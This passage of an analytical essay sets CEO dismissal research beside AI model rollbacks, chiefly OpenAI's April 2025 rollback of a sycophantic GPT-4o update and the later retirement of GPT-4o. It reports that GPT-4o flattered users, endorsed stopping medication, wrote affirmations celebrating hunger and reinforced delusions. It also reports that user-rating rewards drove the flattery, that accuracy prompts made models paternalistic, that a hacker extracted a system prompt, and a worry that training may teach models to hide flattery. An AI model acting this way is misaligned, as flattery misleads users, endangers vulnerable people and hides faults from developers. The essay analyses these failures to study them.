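These results show that the evidence for an industry effect is fragile, but they don't show that boards ignore the industry. For departures of all kinds, the estimates are precise enough to rule out an industry effect more than about a quarter as large as the effect of the company's own returns. For dismissals reported by the press at larger companies, the margin of error is much wider. With logarithmic returns, it includes both no effect and an effect nearly as large as that of the company's own returns, and Jenter and Kanaan's figure of 60% is well within that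 range. Counting every departure avoids the press's bias, but it can make a change in outright dismissals hard to detect, because they are rare and retirements are much more common.

Fee and colleagues found one exception, at financial companies during the 2008 crisis, where poor industry performance went with more departures. The result mostly held up in their own checks. In the 2018 version of the paper, they call the evidence for a general industry effect "both weak and fragile", which is a fair description.

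In *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021), Flepp tested for outcome bias without measuring industry performance. He compared companies whose shares had returned slightly more than zero over the year with companies whose shares had returned slightly less. A return of 0.1% rather than −0.1% is almost no evidence of a chief executive's ability. Yet across about 28,000 company-years, chief executives just above zero were 1.9 percentage points less likely to be dismissed, which roughly halved their risk. Narrowly beating the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reduced the risk by a similar amount.

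Between 1993 and 2018, whether a company's return was above zero came to have less effect on dismissals, and whether it beat the index came to have more. Boards had apparently adopted a better benchmark but then put too much weight on whether a company was above or below it. A developer would make the same mistake by treating a version that scored slightly below its predecessor as a failure and one that scored slightly above as a success.

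Flepp and Meier (2024) later made the same kind of comparison in *Struck by Luck*. They report that luck mattered less when directors were experienced and more when misinformed institutional investors were pressuring the board. The objection about labels may apply here too. If a small loss makes observers more likely to call a departure a dismissal, some of the difference at zero comes from the labeling.

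### Shortfalls against expectations

Boards also compare results with expectations. Puffer and Weintrop (1991) used financial analysts' earnings forecasts as a stand-in for boards' expectations, and found that chief executives tended to leave when earnings fell short of them. Farrell and Whidbee (2003), in *Impact of firm performance expectations on CEO turnover and replacement decisions*, likewise concluded that boards focus on how far performance deviates from expectations rather than on performance alone. The link was stronger when many analysts followed the company or when their forecasts agreed. That makes sense, because a miss is more informative when the forecast was more certain.

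The weakness of this standard is that a shortfall depends on the forecast as well as the result. Football clubs don't set the bookmakers' odds, but van Ours points out that expectations in business can be manipulated. An executive who promises too much can therefore look like a failure after a respectable year, and so can an AI model whose developer oversold it at launch.

*Big Shoes to Fill*, a study of American chief executives, found that boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive for underperformance if the company was doing well before the appointment. This can be reasonable because the quality of a company's assets tends to last, so when a strong company weakens under a new leader, the leader is more likely to be the cause. The effect was larger when there was more uncertainty about the company and faded the longer the chief executive had been in office, as one would expect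 if boards were learning.

Some boards seem to allow for regression to the mean. The University at Buffalo (2020) describes a study by Inho Suk and colleagues of more than 1,500 changes of chief executive from 1993 to 2017. Boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor earnings if the company's earnings tended to persist from one period to the next. They were more patient when earnings were erratic, since a bad result was then likely to be temporary. Persistence here is much like reliability in the formula, and the boards adjusted in the right direction.

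Boards seem to handle older results less well. If a chief executive's ability never changed, a board should count a result from five years ago as much as an equally informative one from last year. Jenter and Lewellen found that boards rely much more on recent results and ignore distant ones, but noted that this could be sensible if a chief executive's quality, or fit with the company, often changes. A developer has less reason to discard an AI model's older record, because the weights stay the same until somebody retrains them. Older results become less relevant mainly when the harness or the work users give the model has changed.

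### Performance after a dismissal

The broadest review of whether dismissals help is a 2013 meta-analysis by Hilger and colleagues of 91 studies published between 1960 and 2010. Van Ours notes that 50 of these studies dealt with the consequences of dismissals. The average effect on later company performance was not statistically different from zero. One possible explanation, in van Ours's summary, is that boards sacrificed chief executives to please investors rather than to improve performance.

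An average over 50 studies with different samples and measures is hard to interpret. It could include both helpful and harmful dismissals, as the football average seems to. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2004) reported that companies' operating performance improved relative to other companies after a change of chief executive, and more so when the successor came from outside. But in *Investor Myopia and CEO Turnover* (2019), Goyal and Low found that dismissals led to worse operating performance, especially at companies whose investors had short horizons.

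The findings depend heavily on how researchers allow for regression to the mean. Researchers measure operating performance from company accounts, and Fee and colleagues note that accounting measures tend to return toward their average after an unusual year. Matched comparisons like those in football would correct for this, but they are harder to make for companies, which differ from one another more than clubs do and provide far fewer results.

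Share prices are a quicker way to judge a dismissal, but the evidence from them also conflicts. Hilger and colleagues found that prices tended to rise when companies announced a dismissal. Jenter and Kanaan found that they fell by an average of about 1.9% over three days, across 791 forced departures. Investors may also learn from a sudden dismissal that the company is in worse trouble than they had realized, so a fall doesn't show that they thought the decision was wrong. The falls were about as large in industry slumps as in booms, so they aren't evidence that investors thought boards were dismissing the wrong people in bad years.

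### Dismissal as a signal to investors

Dismissing a chief executive can help a company even if it fixes nothing, because outsiders may take it as a sign that the board has recognized the problem. This matters most after a scandal, when investors no longer trust what the company tells them.

Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015), in *Of Scapegoats and Signals*, examined how share prices reacted to a change of chief executive after a company had made a material correction to its published accounts. Share prices rose 3.85% when the successor came from outside, before the new chief executive had time to fix anything. Investors reacted worst when the company appointed an interim chief executive or named no successor.

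Gangloff and colleagues argue that a company can succeed either by making the departing chief executive a scapegoat or by signalling a change of direction, and that compromises between the two do less well. The scapegoating theory of baseball dismissals assumed only that fans wanted someone to blame, and here investors take the fans' place. But investors may have expected an outsider to clean up the accounts, and some may have been right, so the gain of 3.85% doesn't prove that the dismissals were empty gestures.

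The best choice of successor also seems to depend on the kind of failure. Connelly, Shook and colleagues (2021) separate failures of competence from failures of integrity. Investors welcomed outsiders after both. They were indifferent to insiders after a failure of competence, but disliked them after a failure of integrity, presumably because a long-serving colleague might have been involved. They also welcomed interim appointments after integrity failures, whereas the earlier study found a bad reaction to such appointments after false accounts. It isn't clear why the findings differ, since false accounts are often a matter of integrity.

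A signal also has to fit the company's account of what went wrong. Fortune (2023) reports on research by Hersel and coauthors, who combined historical data on large American companies with an experiment using hypothetical cases. Investors react badly if a company blames an accounting problem on a change of computer systems and then fires its finance chief a few weeks later. A company that blames a member of staff for a fault in its AI, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok in 2025, takes a similar risk if the technical evidence suggests another cause.

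Dismissing a chief executive may damage the directors' own reputations. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid, 2025) examines forced departures at large American companies between 2003 and 2017. Many directors sit on several boards, so the researchers looked at how shareholders of the other companies voted on them. After a dismissal, the votes withheld from these directors rose by nearly 20% of the average level, a larger rise than after a lawsuit over the company's shares, and did not fall back over the next three years. The rise followed dismissals that suggested poor oversight, such as those made in reaction to events or without a successor ready. The researchers found no group of directors whose reputation improved.

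This does not necessarily contradict van Ours's argument that dismissal is the safer choice for a board. The comparison was with directors who had not been involved in a forced departure, most of whom presumably had no failing chief executive to deal with. A board whose shareholders have lost faith in the chief executive has to choose between dismissing and keeping them, and the directors might lose even more votes by keeping them.

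Succession planning may reduce some of these costs. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Hwang (2018), in *Changing of the Guards*, found that companies with succession plans relied mainly on company-specific information when they dismissed a chief executive, and that there was less uncertainty around the change. This may be because well-run companies are better at both planning and judging. Still, having a credible successor lets a board compare two people rather than only decide whether it is unhappy with the current one. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is to keep an earlier version in working order and test it regularly on current tasks.

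## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The rollback is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a detailed postmortem and journalists later interviewed many of the people involved.

Researchers call the fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of sycophancy at different stages of training, uses separate tests for whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when it should be giving frank advice.

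### From release to rollback

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The version that did best in trials with users was known internally as HH.

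OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. Over the next two days, staff monitored early usage and feedback while users posted screenshots of ChatGPT's absurd praise. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

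By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to reverse the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it could do quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and this took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI changed the system prompt first and the weights second. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the change. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The new prompt ran briefly with the new weights, so OpenAI could have measured how much of the flattery came from the old prompt, but its postmortem gives no measurements from that period.

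### How user ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI's explanation concerns how it trains a model after the model has learned to predict text. The company first trains the model to imitate good responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the response. The model's eventual behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

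The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless individually can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to user ratings, then:

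total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user rating

| Weight on user ratings, w | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest answer as long as w, the weight on user ratings, is below one third. If two changes each add 0.2 to w, a developer who tests them one at a time will find that training still favours the honest answer, even though it favours the flattering one when both changes are in place.

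OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Neither account describes the most direct test, which would be to retrain the model with everything except the new signal and see whether the flattery went away.

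In a later experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some first consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. The differences are tiny, and a brief experiment is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot every day. But the results suggest that people like validation only up to a point, which may be why users who tried HH before launch liked it and many others soon found it ridiculous.

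### The evidence before the launch

Most of OpenAI's evidence favoured launching. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. Its A/B test also looked good. In this kind of canary release, a small number of users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with those of other users. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

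The A/B test was badly suited to catching the model's flattery. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would score well for doing so. More users or a longer trial would have made the result more precise but would not have removed this bias.

Experienced OpenAI staff also talked to each new version, a step the company called a "vibe check", and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI wrote in the postmortem that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the warning was more specific than the postmortem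 suggests.

None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to choose between trusting the good scores and heeding the testers' unease. It launched the update because users had responded well to it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

People who make that judgement know how the launch turned out, and they may be as unfair to OpenAI as Baron and Hershey's students were to the physician whose patient died. OpenAI has not said how often its testers objected to updates that turned out fine. If the testers had doubts about most releases, overruling them once more was less reckless than it now looks.

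But the lack of a sycophancy test was a mistake regardless of what happened afterwards. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic, a rival developer, had built an evaluation for it in 2022. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, quotes Anthropic's warning from that year that training on human feedback "may actively incentivize models to retain" sycophancy. Good scores for mathematics or general helpfulness did not show whether the model flattered users, so the testers' impressions were the best evidence OpenAI had.

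### What prompted the rollback

Much of the public reaction was ridicule. The software developer Willison (2025) highlighted an example in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes ChatGPT reassuring a user who claimed to have saved a toaster at the expense of three cows and two cats.

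Other examples pointed to safety risks. One screenshot appeared to show ChatGPT telling a user that it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication. Another user, who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. That exchange harmed nobody, but it shows how the model might respond to someone who is really ill.

It isn't clear which of these examples OpenAI's leaders had seen by Sunday night. They had the complaints, two days of usage data and the testers' earlier doubts. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. But they had no measure of harm. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

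OpenAI's public explanation changed over the following days. On 29 April, Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* that Altman had promised fixes "asap". OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that sycophantic conversations could "cause distress". The postmortem of 2 May went further and listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as safety concerns.

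This sequence suggests that OpenAI rolled back the update mainly because of dissatisfaction and embarrassment, with safety probably a secondary reason. Staff may have been more worried about safety in private than the early statements imply, but the published evidence doesn't show it.

By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated, from conversations sampled after it released GPT-5 in August, that 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure measures the effect of the April update, because some of the troubling conversations had begun in March and OpenAI's estimate does not show how many users became ill because of a chatbot. Both figures also came too late to influence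 the decision on 27 April.

Even if OpenAI rolled back the update mainly because of ridicule, it had good grounds to do so. The complaints began right after the update and described the same fault, so they were unlikely to be a coincidence. The screenshots users shared were good evidence that something had changed, although they were a poor guide to how often the model flattered users because people share the funniest examples. Restoring the old version also had small downsides compared with the possible harm of waiting for better measurements.

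### Whether the rollback worked

Restoring old weights removes whatever an update added to them, which gives a developer a certainty that no football club has when it rehires a manager. But the version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and it was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went no further back because the March update had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the latest cause of the problem and left an earlier one in place. (*The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives the restored version as one from November 2024, but the employees' account fits Altman's remark better.)

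Early checks on the restored version could not show how much better it was than the withdrawn version, HH. A reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supported any human being a literal deity. The answer was sensible, but HH might have given it too. A useful test would have been to ask both versions the same questions many times. OpenAI had both versions, but its postmortem gives no sycophancy score for either.

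In May 2025, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them. The answer may depend on the test. *Syco-bench* has four, which measure whether a model takes the user's side in an argument, shifts its position to match the user's, favours ideas credited to the user, and goes along with delusions. Scores on the four are only weakly related across models, so a version could pass one and fail another.

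*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative independent evidence on GPT-4o after the rollback. It compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, which replaced it as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. Another AI model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudoscientific ideas in 20-turn conversations, starting from 14 different prompts. Research assistants pasted the messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website and graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user.

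In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after allowing for severity. The conversations were designed to be difficult, so the result does not describe everyday use. It also cannot show how much the rollback helped, because the study did not include HH and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o again since. But it shows that GPT-4o still had a serious problem months after the rollback.

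The study also ran the same conversations through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, although OpenAI describes the API version as a way to evaluate the model in ChatGPT. Differences in the harness, the software around the model, are a likely reason. One API version also reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart. Anyone who checks a rollback through the API may therefore be testing something quite different from what ChatGPT users get.

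### Sycophancy in later models

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 appears to have reduced sycophancy more convincingly than the rollback did. In the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's testing, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new default model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Kirgis and colleagues, using their own prompts and graders, also found GPT-5 less sycophantic, though it remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

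There is less sign of progress across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and counted the arguments for and against what the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments in favour than against, and there was no significant trend after 2024. This is consistent with the improvement in GPT-5, because a model can stop praising users excessively and still give them a one-sided list of arguments.

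Their experiment also suggests that ordinary sycophancy harms decisions less than most experts expect. After consulting the normal chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect, so the extra flattery removed most of the benefit of the advice. These results are averages over decisions about topics such as money and policy, and they provide little evidence about the rare user who is becoming delusional.

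In other measurements from 2026, sycophancy rates varied by model and subject. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found rates of 12% for OpenAI's GPT models and 40% for those of Mistral, a French developer. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding of sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality. A low average can therefore conceal frequent flattery on the subjects where people are most easily misled.

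Reducing sycophancy can make a model paternalistic or stubborn, so a developer that tests a fix only for sycophancy could release a model with the opposite fault. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models with and without a system prompt telling them to put accuracy first. The prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them all fail more often in scenarios that test for excessive paternalism. The failure rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly found that models that deferred less to users also tended to be less willing to revise an answer when they had good reason to.

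Adler, quoted by Goldman, also worried that training a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid obvious flattery. A lower score would then partly reflect better concealment.

### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

Before April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress. In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat these faults, and problems with a model's personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would rely on testers' impressions if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to explain the known limitations of each update.

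OpenAI has kept at least part of this promise. It published sycophancy results for GPT-5 three months later. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, it added more evaluations, including one for emotional reliance, and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI still included mental health among the safety evaluations in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, for which it tested models at their lowest reasoning settings because most people use them that way.

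Published scores show that OpenAI now measures these behaviours, but not that it would hold back a popular model because of a bad result. A launch that it had delayed or cancelled for that reason would be much stronger evidence.

OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to launch popular models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures on which HH had beaten its rivals.

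## The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 and its return

GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for a little over three months after the April rollback. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users protested, and within days paying customers could choose GPT-4o again. GPT-5 stayed the default, so this was a smaller reversal than the one in April, when OpenAI withdrew the new version altogether.

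### From removal to return

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 among the models that GPT-5 replaced for signed-in users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes release notes from the same day stating that old conversations would reopen in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. The old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, with no notice period, but remained available through the API.

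On 8 August, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. It returned that weekend behind a "show legacy models" setting, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On 12 August OpenAI put it back in the main menu for all paying users, but free users did not get it back. Paying users could also switch on o3 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 returned only for the $200-a-month Pro plan because, Altman wrote, "it costs a lot of GPUs". He also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed GPT-4o again.

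### What users were complaining about

Some of the disappointment came from the expectations OpenAI had set. It had advertised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" and compared GPT-5 to a helpful friend with a PhD. The model's headline scores, such as 94.6% on a mathematics competition, came from tests at high reasoning effort, which OpenAI described in a note as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Users whose questions went to the fast version of GPT-5 got weaker performance.

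But expectations don't seem to have been the main cause. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used language models to classify Reddit posts from before and after each major release. GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI model they studied. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. The complaints that grew most were about removed features, forced upgrades, worse performance and inconsistent behaviour. Complaints about a gap between promise and product had risen far more, by 19.4 points, in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o after demonstrating voice and video features that most people couldn't yet use.

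A second cause was a fault in the harness. GPT-5 in ChatGPT consisted of a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that chose which one answered each question. In an 8 August update reproduced in Willison (2025), Altman wrote that the router had not worked for "a chunk of the day" at launch, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI repaired the router, adjusted how it chose between the models, and promised to show users which model was answering. Users who were unimpressed by GPT-5 on the first day may have been reacting to the router fault.

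Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, presents the router as central to the backlash. The router was probably an important reason for the early complaints about quality, but it doesn't explain why people asked for GPT-4o in particular. Even a working router didn't guarantee a large improvement. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 well above its predecessor, but thought the fast version was "not much better than GPT-4o" apart from its personality and reduced sycophancy.

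Many users disliked GPT-5's personality, which they found cold. Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback to AI developers, tested this complaint without the router. It had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations about personal matters, such as dating or a bad day, and compare replies from the two models without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. They noted sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's conversations and 2% of GPT-5's, and marked down both models for sounding robotic more than half the time.

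Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 408 conversations to GPT-5's 366 in Surge's test. If the evaluators had no preference, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in eight, so the result isn't the clear preference for GPT-4o that Surge calls it. The two personalities were close to evenly matched among people with no history with either. That makes it unlikely that GPT-5's manner was simply worse, and suggests that much of the anger came from people who had got used to GPT-4o.

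*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user described losing a "partner in my creative business" without notice. Another wrote of a named companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

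The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who use a hashtag calling for GPT-4o's return are not typical ChatGPT users. Still, the posts show that the protest was about more than grief, because some users' prompts and working habits had stopped producing the results they relied on. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, suggests interpreting #keep4o as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability, but that interpretation doesn't fit these users.

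Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to protest in terms of users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that the forced switch turned private grievances into a collective protest. This is plausible, but part of the association is nearly true by definition, since complaining that a company took away a choice is already close to claiming a right.

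### The complaints and the measurements

GPT-5 was better than the model it replaced on most of OpenAI's own measures. The company had already found it much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, both in tests and in real traffic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT with web browsing on, GPT-5's fast model produced 44% fewer responses containing a major factual error than GPT-4o, and the share of its claims that were wrong was 26% lower.

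The improvement was much smaller on other tests. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, GPT-5's fast model answered 46% correctly without web access, against 44% for GPT-4o. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports that Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they make things up, found rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o, a difference too small for users to notice. The fast model was worse than GPT-4o in a few areas. It produced threatening hate speech more often when prompted, a statistically significant difference, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was worse at following system instructions when a user's message conflicted with them.

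None of these tests measured what many of the protesters had valued. A model can make fewer factual errors and still be a worse partner for writing fiction or less comforting to talk to. In the launch post, OpenAI had warned that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, but it expected GPT-5's other gains to make up for this.

### Why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back

OpenAI reversed GPT-4o's removal too quickly to have measured much. Altman promised the model's return about a day after GPT-5 launched, when the router had only just started working again. OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default and fixed the router. If it had thought GPT-5 was the worse model, it could have made GPT-4o the default again for everyone, as it had restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April.

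Later in August OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". A developer quoted the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, and complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in replies. OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests.

Public pressure clearly affected the timing of GPT-4o's return. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that called the change "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that people were cancelling subscriptions. OpenAI restored the model for subscribers, who could cancel. Free users had also lost it without warning, and a company mainly concerned about their consent would have given them at least a few weeks to adjust.

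But the users who pressed for GPT-4o's return had lost something real. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Those reasons justify a transition period whichever model is better. Restoring GPT-4o was therefore a good way to give users a choice, but it did not address complaints about GPT-5 itself.

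It is harder to tell how much the return calmed users. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that sentiment partly recovered around the release of GPT-5.1 in November, mainly because people complained less about GPT-5. But the period before that release included the aftermath of an unusually bad launch, and anger at its peak tends to fade, so sentiment might have improved just as much after a release that changed very little.

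Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in September, after GPT-4o came back, OpenAI began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. OpenAI saw this as a safety measure, but it partly undid GPT-4o's return for users who had wanted the model back precisely because of how it handled such conversations. About 8% of the #keep4o posts that Wu could classify were mainly about such interventions.

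### Retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Those 15 days were arguably not "plenty" of notice for people who had needed more time in August. OpenAI later gave more notice for models that far fewer people had protested about. When it announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 in May 2026, it gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

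OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o mainly because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more warmth, better support for creative work and settings for adjusting ChatGPT's tone, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

The 0.1% figure is less decisive than it looks. OpenAI's mental health estimate implied that ChatGPT had about 800 million users, 0.1% of whom is 800,000 people. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so its share among those who could must have been higher. Usage also depends heavily on the default, which is why most people used GPT-4o before August and GPT-5.2 in January. The low figure shows that few people would notice the retirement, but it doesn't measure how badly the retirement would affect them.

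Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them by theme and by the reasons given. The daily number of posts peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. Even if every account belonged to someone who used GPT-4o daily, that would be less than 1% of such users, so the posts can't show what the rest thought.

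Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent, and a post could count under two of these reasons. Only 2% of all the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published three days before the retirement, describes users who tried to preserve what they had.

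There was a serious safety case for removing GPT-4o, though OpenAI's announcement did not mention safety. GPT-4o behaved far more harmfully than GPT-5 in the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues simulated. In August, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" (quoted by Willison). In November, an OpenAI technical staff member who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

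In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. These allegations don't establish how often GPT-4o harmed people or whether another model would have behaved differently. But together with the test results, they gave OpenAI reason to want vulnerable users off GPT-4o despite its popularity.

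Attachment complicates the safety argument for retiring a model, because someone who depends on the model for emotional support may be at risk both from it and from losing it overnight. Willison credits this point to Casey Fiesler, a professor who discussed the change on TikTok. The safety reasons for retiring a model are therefore also reasons to warn users and help them through the change, unless waiting would be more dangerous.

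By February, OpenAI was probably right to remove GPT-4o, since better-tested successors were available and the evidence of risk had grown. Users' strongest complaint was about how the company did it. If safety was a reason, OpenAI should have said so and explained why paying customers could use GPT-4o for six months after it had replaced the model for everyone else. Otherwise, it had little reason not to give users more notice.

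### Keeping retired models

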